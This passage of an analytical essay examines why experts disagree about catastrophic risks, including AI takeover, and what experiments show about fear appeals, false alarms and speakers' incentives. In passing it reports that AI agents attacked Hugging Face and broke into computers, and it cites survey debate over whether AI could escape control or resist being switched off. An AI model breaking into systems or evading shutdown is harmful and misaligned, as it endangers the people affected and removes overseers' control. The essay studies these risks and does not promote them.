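Severin Field's survey helps explain why experts disagree about the odds. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published on machine learning, and 111 replied. Their answers tended to fall into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off if they misbehaved, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself and might escape control.

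One of the clearest disagreements was over whether "we can always just turn off our AIs". Overall, 35% agreed, but on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3. On timing, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Todd's results are a good reason to revise the answer about timing, but they have much less bearing on whether AI can be turned off.

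Field suggests that many sceptics do not know the arguments. Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Of those who knew about methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

The survey does not show that learning the arguments makes people worried, since people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. The link was also weak in places. Familiarity with instrumental convergence explained only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought others overstated the risk. Only about one in ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The safety researchers also knew slightly less than other experts about ordinary machine learning, so each side can point to a gap in the other's knowledge.

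The two groups' views overlapped. While 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Because these add up to 120%, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Their position, that the risks are overstated but still deserve work, is close to the case for measured preparation. Field also had people read a short passage about AI and then answer again, but their opinions hardly changed.

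## What experiments show about warnings and false alarms

Christiano and Amodei hope their warnings will make companies and governments act. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments, mostly about health, on whether frightening messages prompt action. Experiments on AI warnings are newer, and most measure what people believe shortly after reading or hearing one.

### Do frightening messages work?

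A "fear appeal" is a message that tries to persuade people by describing the harm they may suffer if they ignore its advice. In a typical experiment, one group reads a frightening leaflet about smoking and another reads a milder one or none. Researchers compare the groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people.

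On average, the more frightening message moved people towards its advice by 0.29 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. This modest effect was larger for some messages than for others.

| Message | Effect, in standard deviations | Share of comparison group that the average warned person outscored |
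|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 61% |
| Told people that they could protect themselves | 0.43 | 67% |
| Did not tell them this | 0.21 | 58% |
| Recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated | 0.43 | 67% |
| Recommended something people must keep doing, such as exercising | 0.21 | 58% |

Most of these figures come from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too. A few researchers varied the reassurance within one experiment. Wong and Cappella tested anti-smoking messages and found that the threat had no effect on smokers' intention to quit when the message did little to persuade them that they could. When the message did more to persuade them, the threat's effect was 0.81. Ordoñana and colleagues found almost no difference between the two versions in another experiment, but had fewer than 50 people in each comparison.

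In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones. A speaker who has already described a danger clearly may therefore gain little from adding a headline about the end of humanity.

Messages that stressed only the severity of the harm changed attitudes and intentions, but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that also stressed the listener's own risk changed all three. This is a problem for anyone warning about an unlikely catastrophe, because they can easily describe the harm but cannot honestly tell listeners that it will probably happen to them.

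Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). She was describing averages, and some individual experiments did backfire. In one from 1966, the more frightening message made smokers much less likely to follow its advice. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing dispute in which critics argue that frightening messages make people defensive and work only in very rare cases.

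### When the listener cannot avert the danger

The extended parallel process model, an influential theory, predicts that people who feel threatened will deal with the danger if they think they can. If they think they can't, they deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the message, rejecting it or playing down the threat. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises the theory.

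Tannenbaum and colleagues found that warnings were less effective when they did not tell people they could protect themselves, but still helped on average. This does not show what happens when people have no way to protect themselves. A smoker whose leaflet never mentions quitting still knows that quitting is possible, whereas a citizen who hears about an AI takeover can only vote, protest or write to a politician, with little chance of changing the outcome alone.

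Most of the experiments concerned health. The average effect was about the same for other subjects, which is somewhat reassuring, but only 13 of the 248 samples dealt with the environment or society. Those 13 samples had an average effect of 0.24, with a margin of error from near zero to 0.45.

Some listeners can do much more than others about a distant danger. A hospital's computer manager can replace vulnerable encryption, and a research funder can refuse to pay for work on mirror bacteria. The fear-appeal results probably apply better to these listeners, particularly when they can finish the action.

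*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for people who work on catastrophic risks, recommends choosing an audience that can act. It gives the example of a vaccination campaign that will fail, however well written its message is, because the people it targets cannot afford the vaccine.

### Do false alarms destroy trust?

The same guide states that people will be more suspicious of an organisation that has been wrong before. This is plausible, but the guide cites no experiment to support it. Tornado warnings offer a way to test the idea, because American forecasters issue many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms.

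In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, after adjusting for tornado strength and other differences. When an area's false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and injuries 14–32% higher.

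This is serious evidence because it is based on real casualties. But Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways nobody measured.

Later research casts doubt on the idea that false alarms make people complacent. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Residents overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings, and their guesses about how many were false were unrelated to the true rate in their county. The true rate also did not predict whether they reported taking shelter. People are unlikely to lose trust because of a false-alarm rate they haven't noticed. However, these self-reports are weaker evidence than casualty records.

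The damage from false alarms may also depend on whether the forecast includes a probability. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had participants decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Advice with a very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. When the forecast also gave the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Someone told there is a 30% chance of ice has less reason to think the forecaster was wrong if none forms.

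Tornado warnings come so often that people can learn how reliable they are. A warning about the year 2000 bug or mirror bacteria may come only once, and if the predicted harm doesn't happen, people learn very little about how reliable the person who gave the warning is.

Suppose a scientist gives a 10% chance of disaster, and a listener thinks the scientist is equally likely to be right or to be exaggerating tenfold, in which case the true chance is 1%. If no disaster happens, the listener's confidence that the scientist was right should fall only from 50% to 48%. After 20 separate warnings like this and no disaster, it should fall to 13%.

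The preparedness paradox also doesn't apply to tornado warnings, because sheltering in a basement cannot stop a tornado. The tornado studies are therefore a poor guide to how much trust a scientist would lose after one warning about a new technology.

### How much AI warnings change beliefs

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed the argument with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, who raised objections. The audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

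The survey's 89 respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from about 51% to 57%. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and each answer was reported as the midpoint of its range. The median is the 45th answer when all 89 are put in order, so it could jump 20 points when a few people moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

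The people who knew least changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The people who had heard only a little also gained the most confidence in their answers. The discussion may have given them good reasons to be more worried, or they may simply have found one skilled speaker persuasive.

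This audience was unusual. People had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, without assuming that companies would go unimpeded, their median answer was 5%. The Harvard survey had no comparison group, and some people may have given higher answers because they thought the speaker wanted them to. Soares was also testing the effect of his own talk. The results show that an event like this can change what some interested people say they believe, but not how the general public would respond.

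In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested people who had not chosen to hear a warning. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying it "thinks", changes readers' opinions. This wording made little or no difference. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of extracts about the severe dangers of AI, including a warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

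The 97 people in the Doomsday group became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. The evidence for the first change was very strong. The answers on testing were about 37 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they had not.

It was unclear whether the packet, which described catastrophe, made people more worried about losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to measure. They also changed the questions about safety testing, which may explain part of the apparent change in those answers. The result about society is more reliable because readers answered the same question both times.

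### Do stories of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics say that warnings about AI takeover draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

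The extinction stories made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The stories did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. There was no such fall in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

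In every group in the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. So a few frightening headlines probably don't make ordinary readers forget about present problems, though reading such headlines for years might have a different effect.

The critics may have a stronger case about institutions. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a parliament has limited time for new laws and a research funder has a limited budget. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the experiments do not show whether talk of existential risk affects what regulators attend to, what gets funded and which experts are chosen. Testing that would require records of what institutions did before and after such warnings became common.

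### Does a nearer date make people act?

If people ignore dangers because they are distant, a nearer date should make them more willing to prepare. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog. They told one group that AI capable of replacing many workers might arrive in 2026. The date was 2030 for a second group and 2060 for a third, and a control group received no date.

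According to a study abstract reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts that AI would take jobs sooner generally did not increase concern about losing jobs. They also did not increase support for retraining workers, limiting automation or paying everyone a basic income. Taken together, the three forecasts made people more concerned than the control group but did not change which policies they supported. Hearing that AI might take jobs seems to have affected concern more than hearing when.

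One possible explanation is that many participants did not believe the forecast. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that their estimates of when job losses would happen hardly changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that announcing a nearer date has little effect, but weaker evidence about what people would do if they believed it.

The study also concerned jobs, not an AI takeover, and asked about policies that many people already have political opinions about. A computer manager who learns that encryption may fail in 2030 instead of 2040 has a more practical reason to care about the date. Google and Filippo Valsorda changed their plans in 2026 partly because they expected a code-breaking quantum computer sooner. Their decisions, though not experimental evidence, suggest that a date matters more to someone who has a schedule to change.

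### From belief to action

Changing people's opinions is easier than changing their behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, concludes that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed one group a tetanus flipchart with frightening material and another group a version without it, and detected no difference in vaccination rates.

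Research on AI warnings has the same gap. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants a chance to sign a petition for responsible AI, but their main article does not report the result. Menon and Zhang measured support for policies, which is closer to action than worry is, and found no change.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would do most to get them to act, for instance by contacting a politician or adding their name to a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages chosen at random from 18 and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

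The researchers conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Their method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether even the highest-ranked one would lead anyone to act, for example by writing a letter. The lowest-ranked message might still persuade some people. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

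Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to demand stronger rules on AI, so they have a practical reason to find out what works, but they also favour a particular strategy. They argue that people reject messages about extinction partly because they avoid thinking about death. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals that mentioned death usually still worked, which gives little support to that explanation. It seems more likely that people reject these messages because there is nothing they can do as individuals.

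The test also took place in October 2025, before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Campaigners who warn about loss of control can now describe real incidents, so the same messages might rank differently today.

Internet searches roughly indicate what people do without a researcher asking. Trippenbach and colleagues report that few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the well-known open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that a specific harm to someone's child prompted more interest in rules than warnings of human extinction had, though searching takes very little effort and other news may have contributed.

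Researchers also know little about how long the effects of AI warnings last. The Harvard survey took place on one evening, and Hou and colleagues measured opinions in a single session averaging 38 minutes. Most fear-appeal studies share this weakness. About four in five of the samples Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed gave their answers on the day they saw the message. In the 27 samples measured more than two weeks later, the average effect was no smaller, so a frightening message can have a lasting effect, at least when it gives advice that people can follow.

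The effect of a warning about a distant danger has to last much longer than two weeks, because preparation may take ten years. Researchers could test whether it lasts by sending different versions of an encryption warning to randomly chosen hospitals and checking a year later how many had started replacing their systems. Such a trial would measure what the warning was meant to achieve, among people able to act on it.

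## Who gains from warning and who gains from calming

What the public hears about a danger depends on what experts choose to say, and experts consider more than the danger itself. A warning can sell a product or ruin a reputation, while reassurance can protect an investment or help a laboratory open a new machine. The circumstances in which people had to choose between warning and reassuring differed greatly across the six cases.

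| Case | Did anyone know the date? | Did experts agree on the odds? | Cost of preparation | Who warned | Who calmed | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 bug | yes | no | roughly $200–500 billion worldwide | consultants, government auditors, some economists | Quiggin; Koskinen, while repairs continued | hundreds of failures but no serious disruption |
| Particle colliders | yes, the day each machine started | nearly all physicists thought the risk negligible | safety reviews, or giving up the machine | Wagner and a few scientists | Brookhaven and CERN | no harm |
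| Mirror bacteria | no, probably 10–30 years away | no | little money so far, but some lost research | 38 scientists, some from the field itself | Zhu, Ellington | nobody has made one |
| Quantum computers | no, from about 2030 to never | no | years of engineering, with no agreed total | Mosca, Aaronson, Valsorda, Carter | Back, Kalai | no code-breaking machine, and a half-finished switch |
| Encryption warnings of December 2026 | not publicly | outsiders could not tell | the same switch, done faster | the NSA, AI companies, Cloudflare's chief executive | Joyce, British officials | no publicly known attack |
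| AI takeover | no, from within a year to never | no, from almost zero to almost certain | safety work, and slower progress if companies pause | Christiano, Yudkowsky, Soares, Amodei | Narayanan, Kapoor, Sacks | AI agents have broken into computers, but no takeover |

Some of the people who calmed the public advised steady preparation, while others dismissed the danger. A few speakers could be listed under both warning and calming. For example, the experts Geller interviewed in December urged calm but also told businesses to move quickly.

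None of the six dangers has yet caused a disaster, so people who warned about them have had far more chances to look foolish than people who reassured the public.

### What a speaker risks by warning

Suppose a scientist puts the chance of a disaster at 5%. If she warns the public, there is a 95% chance that nothing happens and she suffers for raising a false alarm, such as through ridicule or a lost grant. If she reassures the public, there is a 5% chance that the disaster comes and she suffers for missing it. She therefore gains by warning only if a miss would hurt her more than 19 times as much as a false alarm.

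If a disaster would cost the public 200 times as much as preventing it, prevention is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. But if failing to warn of a real disaster would hurt a scientist's career only ten times as much as a false alarm, reassuring people is safer for her unless she thinks the probability is above about 9%. Between 0.5% and 9%, the public would want to be warned, but she would protect her career by playing down the danger.

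A distant date and the preparedness paradox both change the number 19, though not always by much.

| Situation | Chance that a warning looks like a false alarm | Chance that reassurance looks like a miss | How many times worse a miss must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk, and people judge her at the end | 95% | 5% | 19 |
| The same risk spread over 30 years, but people judge her after ten | 98.3% | 1.7% | 59 |
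| Only her warning prompts preparation, which would prevent four in five disasters | 99% | 5% | about 20 |
| Others make the same preparations whatever she says | 99% | 1% | 99 |

The preparedness paradox makes little difference to a scientist whose warning decides whether anyone prepares. If she kept quiet about a real danger, it would cause harm and people would blame her. The paradox matters far more when other people are already preparing. Someone who scoffed at the year 2000 bug in late 1999 took little risk, whether or not the bug had ever been dangerous, because programmers had by then repaired most of the important systems.

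A distant date can also protect the person who warns. If she says clearly that her warning covers 30 years, nobody can fairly call it a false alarm after ten. Both penalties may then come after she has retired, so she will care more about what she gains or loses this year.

These sums leave out the reward for being right. A person who warns alone and turns out to be right may become famous, and an unknown person has little reputation to lose. But an established scientist who raises a false alarm would be ridiculed alone, while her colleagues would share the blame if the whole field stayed calm and missed a real danger.

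Scientists can face severe ridicule when a danger they warned about does not occur. In January 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical above the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole might open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2012) describes how newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf and a scientist at another government agency spoke of "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more such press releases until "we have a complete story to tell". In 2011, an ozone hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica did form over the Arctic. Brysse and colleagues knew of no similar case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too calm.

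### Money, careers and influence

The most obvious reason to warn is to sell the remedy. Consultants charged for year 2000 repairs, and Mosca's company sells protection against quantum computers. Project Eleven, a start-up that Nic Carter's firm invested in, announced that it had raised $20 million to help cryptocurrencies switch to quantum-resistant cryptography. In the press release, its chief executive, Alex Pruden, warned of an "existential risk" to digital assets, and Carter said that public blockchains (the shared records behind cryptocurrencies) had never faced a bigger threat.

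Warnings can also bring research grants, attention and political influence. A scientist who convinces a foundation that people are neglecting a danger may get money to study it. A company that convinces a government of a danger may get to help write the rules. David Sacks suspects Anthropic of trying to do this.

People who calm the public often have something to protect. On 3 December 2026, the day after the American encryption warnings, Bitcoin holders sold at losses totalling about $4 billion, according to CryptoDesk's *Bitcoin Developers Set a January Deadline After the $4 Billion Capitulation* (2026). Investors also withdrew a net $715.6 million from American funds that hold Bitcoin. *Bitcoin Slides 15% on Quantum Warnings, Then Recovers $2,000* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that another $1.4 billion in traders' positions was liquidated. Anyone planning to sell Bitcoin that month had good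 reason to want calm, while someone planning to keep it for ten years had more to gain from an early upgrade, even if the publicity lowered the price for a while.

Researchers and companies can gain from calming the public about the risks of their own work. Physicists at Brookhaven and CERN wanted to run the machines they had spent years building. Ting Zhu wants to build a mirror ribosome, which a strict rule on mirror life might forbid. AI companies that play down the danger of an AI takeover may avoid costly regulation.

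Some experts have an interest in saying nothing. Soghoian writes that if the cryptographers who know about the undisclosed weaknesses broke their promise to keep them secret, they could lose access to information about the most important event in their field during their careers. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that the weaknesses are minor.

It can be hard to tell whether the need for funding pushes scientists towards warning or calming. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, thought that people who played down the danger of global warming did better at getting grants. Climate sceptics often make the opposite claim, that scientists exaggerate to win grants. Hansen recalled that when John Mercer warned in 1978 that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres, scientists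 who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative to others. After Hansen published his own paper on the effects of fossil fuels in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and publicly criticised the paper.

Hansen admitted that such impressions are subjective and that publicity about global warming may have increased funding for the field as a whole. A warning can therefore bring money to a field even if it harms the person who gave it.

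### How much an interest should count

A warning is less informative when the speaker gains from giving it, because the speaker might have given it even if the danger weren't real. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and then hears one of three people warn about it.

| Who warns | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's new estimate |
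|---|---|---|---|
| A company that sells protection | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| An expert with nothing at stake | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| A researcher whose career depends on the dangerous technology | 60% | 2% | 77% |

A listener who takes the speaker for a neutral expert and then learns that she sells protection should lower their estimate of the danger's probability from 50% to 14%. That is still above the 10% they started with before the warning. The discovery is a reason to look for better evidence.

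Motives matter less when outsiders can check the evidence. Google has commercial reasons to say its quantum research is going well, but anyone can check its proof that it has a more efficient attack. The NSA is an even better example. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community regards it as a malicious actor, yet it was the most useful source of technical information about the December discoveries. Valsorda could study the agency's list of methods to remove without trusting its motives.

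A financial interest can also result from a belief. Bitcoinist reports that Carter said he invested in Project Eleven because he had become deeply concerned about quantum computers. ForkLog reports that other Bitcoin users still pointed to a conflict of interest. Carter may have been worried before he had money at stake, but the money could now make it harder for him to change his mind. He also credits conversations with Pruden, who was running the company, with convincing him of the threat.

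The researcher in the last row is the most persuasive because she would rarely warn without a strong reason. Katarzyna Adamala and John Glass were in roughly this position when they warned against mirror bacteria, which they had been working toward. A concession can be persuasive for the same reason. Gil Kalai has argued for years that quantum computers will fail, so his admission that his case is not ironclad is worth taking seriously.

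A personal sacrifice is good evidence that someone giving a warning is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Ross Anderson spent his own money on a country house with a well, partly in case the year 2000 bug caused unrest, but no unrest followed. Listeners also have to consider what the speaker gains, since a biologist who gives up a line of research may become much better known as its critic.

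### Professional customs that mislead outsiders

Even speakers with nothing to gain follow the customs of their profession, and people outside it may not know what those customs are.

Security engineers plan for the most capable attacker who could plausibly exist, because attackers look for the weakest point and fixing one may take years. In December, Cloudflare's Matthew Prince advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected. An engineer would take that as a planning assumption, much as gun owners learn to treat every gun as loaded, but other people could easily take it as news that someone had broken both.

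Physical scientists are more worried about hype. Hansen called their reluctance to speak out "scientific reticence". In the late 1980s he told Congress that strong global warming had begun, and a journalist then reported on a conference where other scientists seemed to disagree with him. Participants told the journalist that most of them would have said in a secret ballot that the warming was probably there. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress things they were reluctant to say themselves. One of Hansen's friends read the article and concluded that Hansen had been wrong.

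Brysse and colleagues call a similar tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They compared forecasts by the IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses were often more pessimistic than those in IPCC reports.

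Scientists may demand more evidence for a dramatic claim because their profession values restraint and they lose their colleagues' respect if they make a dramatic mistake. Statistical custom has a similar effect. Researchers usually report an effect only if chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. This keeps many false discoveries out of journals, but it also causes researchers to miss some real effects. A scientist who privately thinks a danger is 30% likely to be real may correctly say that there is no conclusive evidence of it, and many listeners will take this to mean that the danger is probably not real.

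Leaving out what nobody can calculate also misleads people. In 2007 the IPCC forecast that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century. The panel explained that this range left out possible rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets, which it did not know how to estimate. Hansen complained that the public took the range as a complete forecast and that many journalists reported a "reduced" prediction.

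The evidence for this bias is reasonable but limited. Brysse and colleagues looked at a few climate forecasts, and the IPCC's first report predicted more warming than occurred. Scientific caution can also make a danger sound greater than it is, as when physicists refused to say that a collider disaster was impossible.

Open-source developers, who write software that anyone can inspect and use, distrust pressure from outsiders and prefer to judge one another by their work. This custom helps protect Bitcoin from people who want to change it for their own profit. Back was following it when he complained that Carter was making noise while developers quietly did research. But an ordinary owner of Bitcoin cannot easily tell whether developers are working quietly or not working at all. Bitcoin's developers also have a custom of preparing for unlikely attacks, and Carter appealed to that one. In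 ForkLog's *Quantum Threat to Bitcoin's Value*, he complains that those who deny the risk have abandoned Bitcoin's usual philosophy of being "proactive and paranoid".

People who work on AI safety expect one another to state the probability of a catastrophe. Field cites the researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Numbers show how far apart two people's views are, which phrases such as "cannot rule out" do not. But outsiders may mistake these estimates for measurements. They may also hear different summaries of the same answers. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median risk of 5%, but Kestin and Soares note that the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

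A single figure can also hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. Someone who counts only the known star would put the chance of rolling a star at one in six. Someone who counts every side that could have one would say four in six. Both have the same information, but if they reported only their numbers, listeners would think they disagreed about the die.

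### Whether interests explain the disagreement

A simpler explanation for all these disputes is that people honestly reached different conclusions from the same evidence. One way to test this is to compare people with similar interests. Adamala and Zhu both built careers on mirror-image biology, but only Adamala warned against making mirror ribosomes. Back and Carter both run businesses that depend on Bitcoin. Aaronson and Kalai are both academics who have spent years studying quantum computers. The interest each pair shares cannot explain why they disagree.

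Some people also changed their minds when their interests had not changed. Valsorda changed his after the quantum papers of March 2026, though he had the same job. The immunologist Timothy Hand began to worry about mirror bacteria after he noticed a step at which the immune system might fail. These cases are good evidence that arguments and discoveries matter, though people who change their minds may not be typical.

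Field's survey of AI experts gives mixed evidence on whether people's jobs shape their opinions about AI risk. On a five-point scale of agreement that others overstate catastrophic risks from AI, people in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57, as one would expect if jobs shaped opinions. But if industry staff simply wanted to avoid restrictions, they should also have been the most likely to say that safety work slows progress and wastes time. They were the least likely, averaging 1.86 against 2.29 for academics. Neither pattern is strong evidence, because the survey included fewer than 20 people from industry and only about ten safety researchers. It also cannot show whether jobs change people's opinions or people choose jobs that suit their existing opinions.

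Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They found that academics were more sceptical of explosive self-improvement by AI than staff at leading AI companies were. Company staff may profit from believing in rapid progress, but they also see new models before anyone else. Academics have less money at stake but work in a culture that rewards scepticism. The interviews don't show which of these factors explains the difference. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, so at least six of the eleven current or former company researchers must have named it, even though their own industry does this work. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

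The best evidence that people read the evidence differently comes from a 2023 study, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read and argued over eight weeks, with the typical sceptic spending 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31.

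At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. By the end, the estimates were 20% and 0.12%, still more than 160 times apart. Most of the superforecasters had no obvious financial reason to play down the danger. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they had not misunderstood each other. They also agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most economically useful thinking by 2100.

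The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450. The worried group, whose median date was 2045, reasoned that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction, and were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. The participants looked for events before 2030 that might settle the matter, but the institute expected one of the best events they found to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

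This study does not completely rule out the possibility, which the institute itself raises, that something other than evidence affected people's beliefs. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried participants, so many may have belonged to the same social circle. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds.

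*Why They Disagree* (2025) also concludes that arguments about AI risk are mainly about causes and predictions, and much less about moral values. But its evidence comes from a popular podcast, where few guests would mention a selfish motive. The paper makes no claim about why speakers argued as they did.

Professional customs and honest disagreement are hard to separate because a profession teaches people how to read evidence. An engineer trained to look for the worst attack and a forecaster trained to start from how often something has happened before can study the same facts and honestly reach different conclusions.

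Interests and customs explain what people say in public better than they explain what people believe. CERN's wording became more certain as the safety analysis passed from physicists to a committee. Hansen's colleagues would have voted in secret for a conclusion that they were unwilling to state to Congress. In both cases the evidence was the same, and only the audience or the speaker's position differed.

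It would still be a mistake to trust only people with nothing at stake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment in which several kinds of forecaster predicted AI's scores on difficult tests between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers, whose careers depend on AI, had improved their forecasts, while the superforecasters still predicted too little progress.

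## How to state an uncertain date

An expert with nothing to gain can still mislead people through the form in which she gives her estimate. Suppose she thinks a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. All of these statements are true:

- There is a 99% chance that nothing will happen this year.
- It probably won't happen in the next 30 years.
- There is about a one in four chance that it will happen in the next 30 years.
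- It will probably happen within 70 years.

A 50-year-old who hears the second statement may conclude that the event won't happen in her lifetime, but if she hears the third, she may buy insurance.

### From yearly risk to risk by a date

To convert a yearly risk into a risk over a longer period, work out the chance of escaping every year and subtract it from one:

Risk over *n* years = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)ⁿ

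If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it won't happen in 30 years is 0.99 to the power of 30, or 74%, which leaves a 26% risk. Adding up the yearly risks would give 30%. The difference grows with time, and over 100 years adding gives 100% when the correct figure is 63%.

Flood agencies already use this conversion. Many people think a "1-in-100-year flood" comes once a century. FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood* explains that it has a 1% chance of happening every year, and so a 26% chance of happening during a 30-year mortgage. The American government gives homeowners in high-risk areas much the same figure, one in four, in FEMA's *What’s Your Flood Risk?*

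The period over which a risk is stated can affect what people do. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes online experiments in which more participants kept buying hypothetical flood insurance when they saw the risk over a longer period. One experiment suggested that presenting 1% a year as 10% over ten years could help, but that presenting 0.1% a year as 1% over ten years might not be enough. Insurers could instead present the smaller risk as 18% over 200 years.

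That figure is correct, but 200 years is longer than anyone owns a house. Speakers can make the same risk sound more frightening by choosing a longer period, or more reassuring by choosing a shorter one. It is fairer to use the period that matters to the listener's decision, such as the length of a mortgage.

### Several dates, one event and a name

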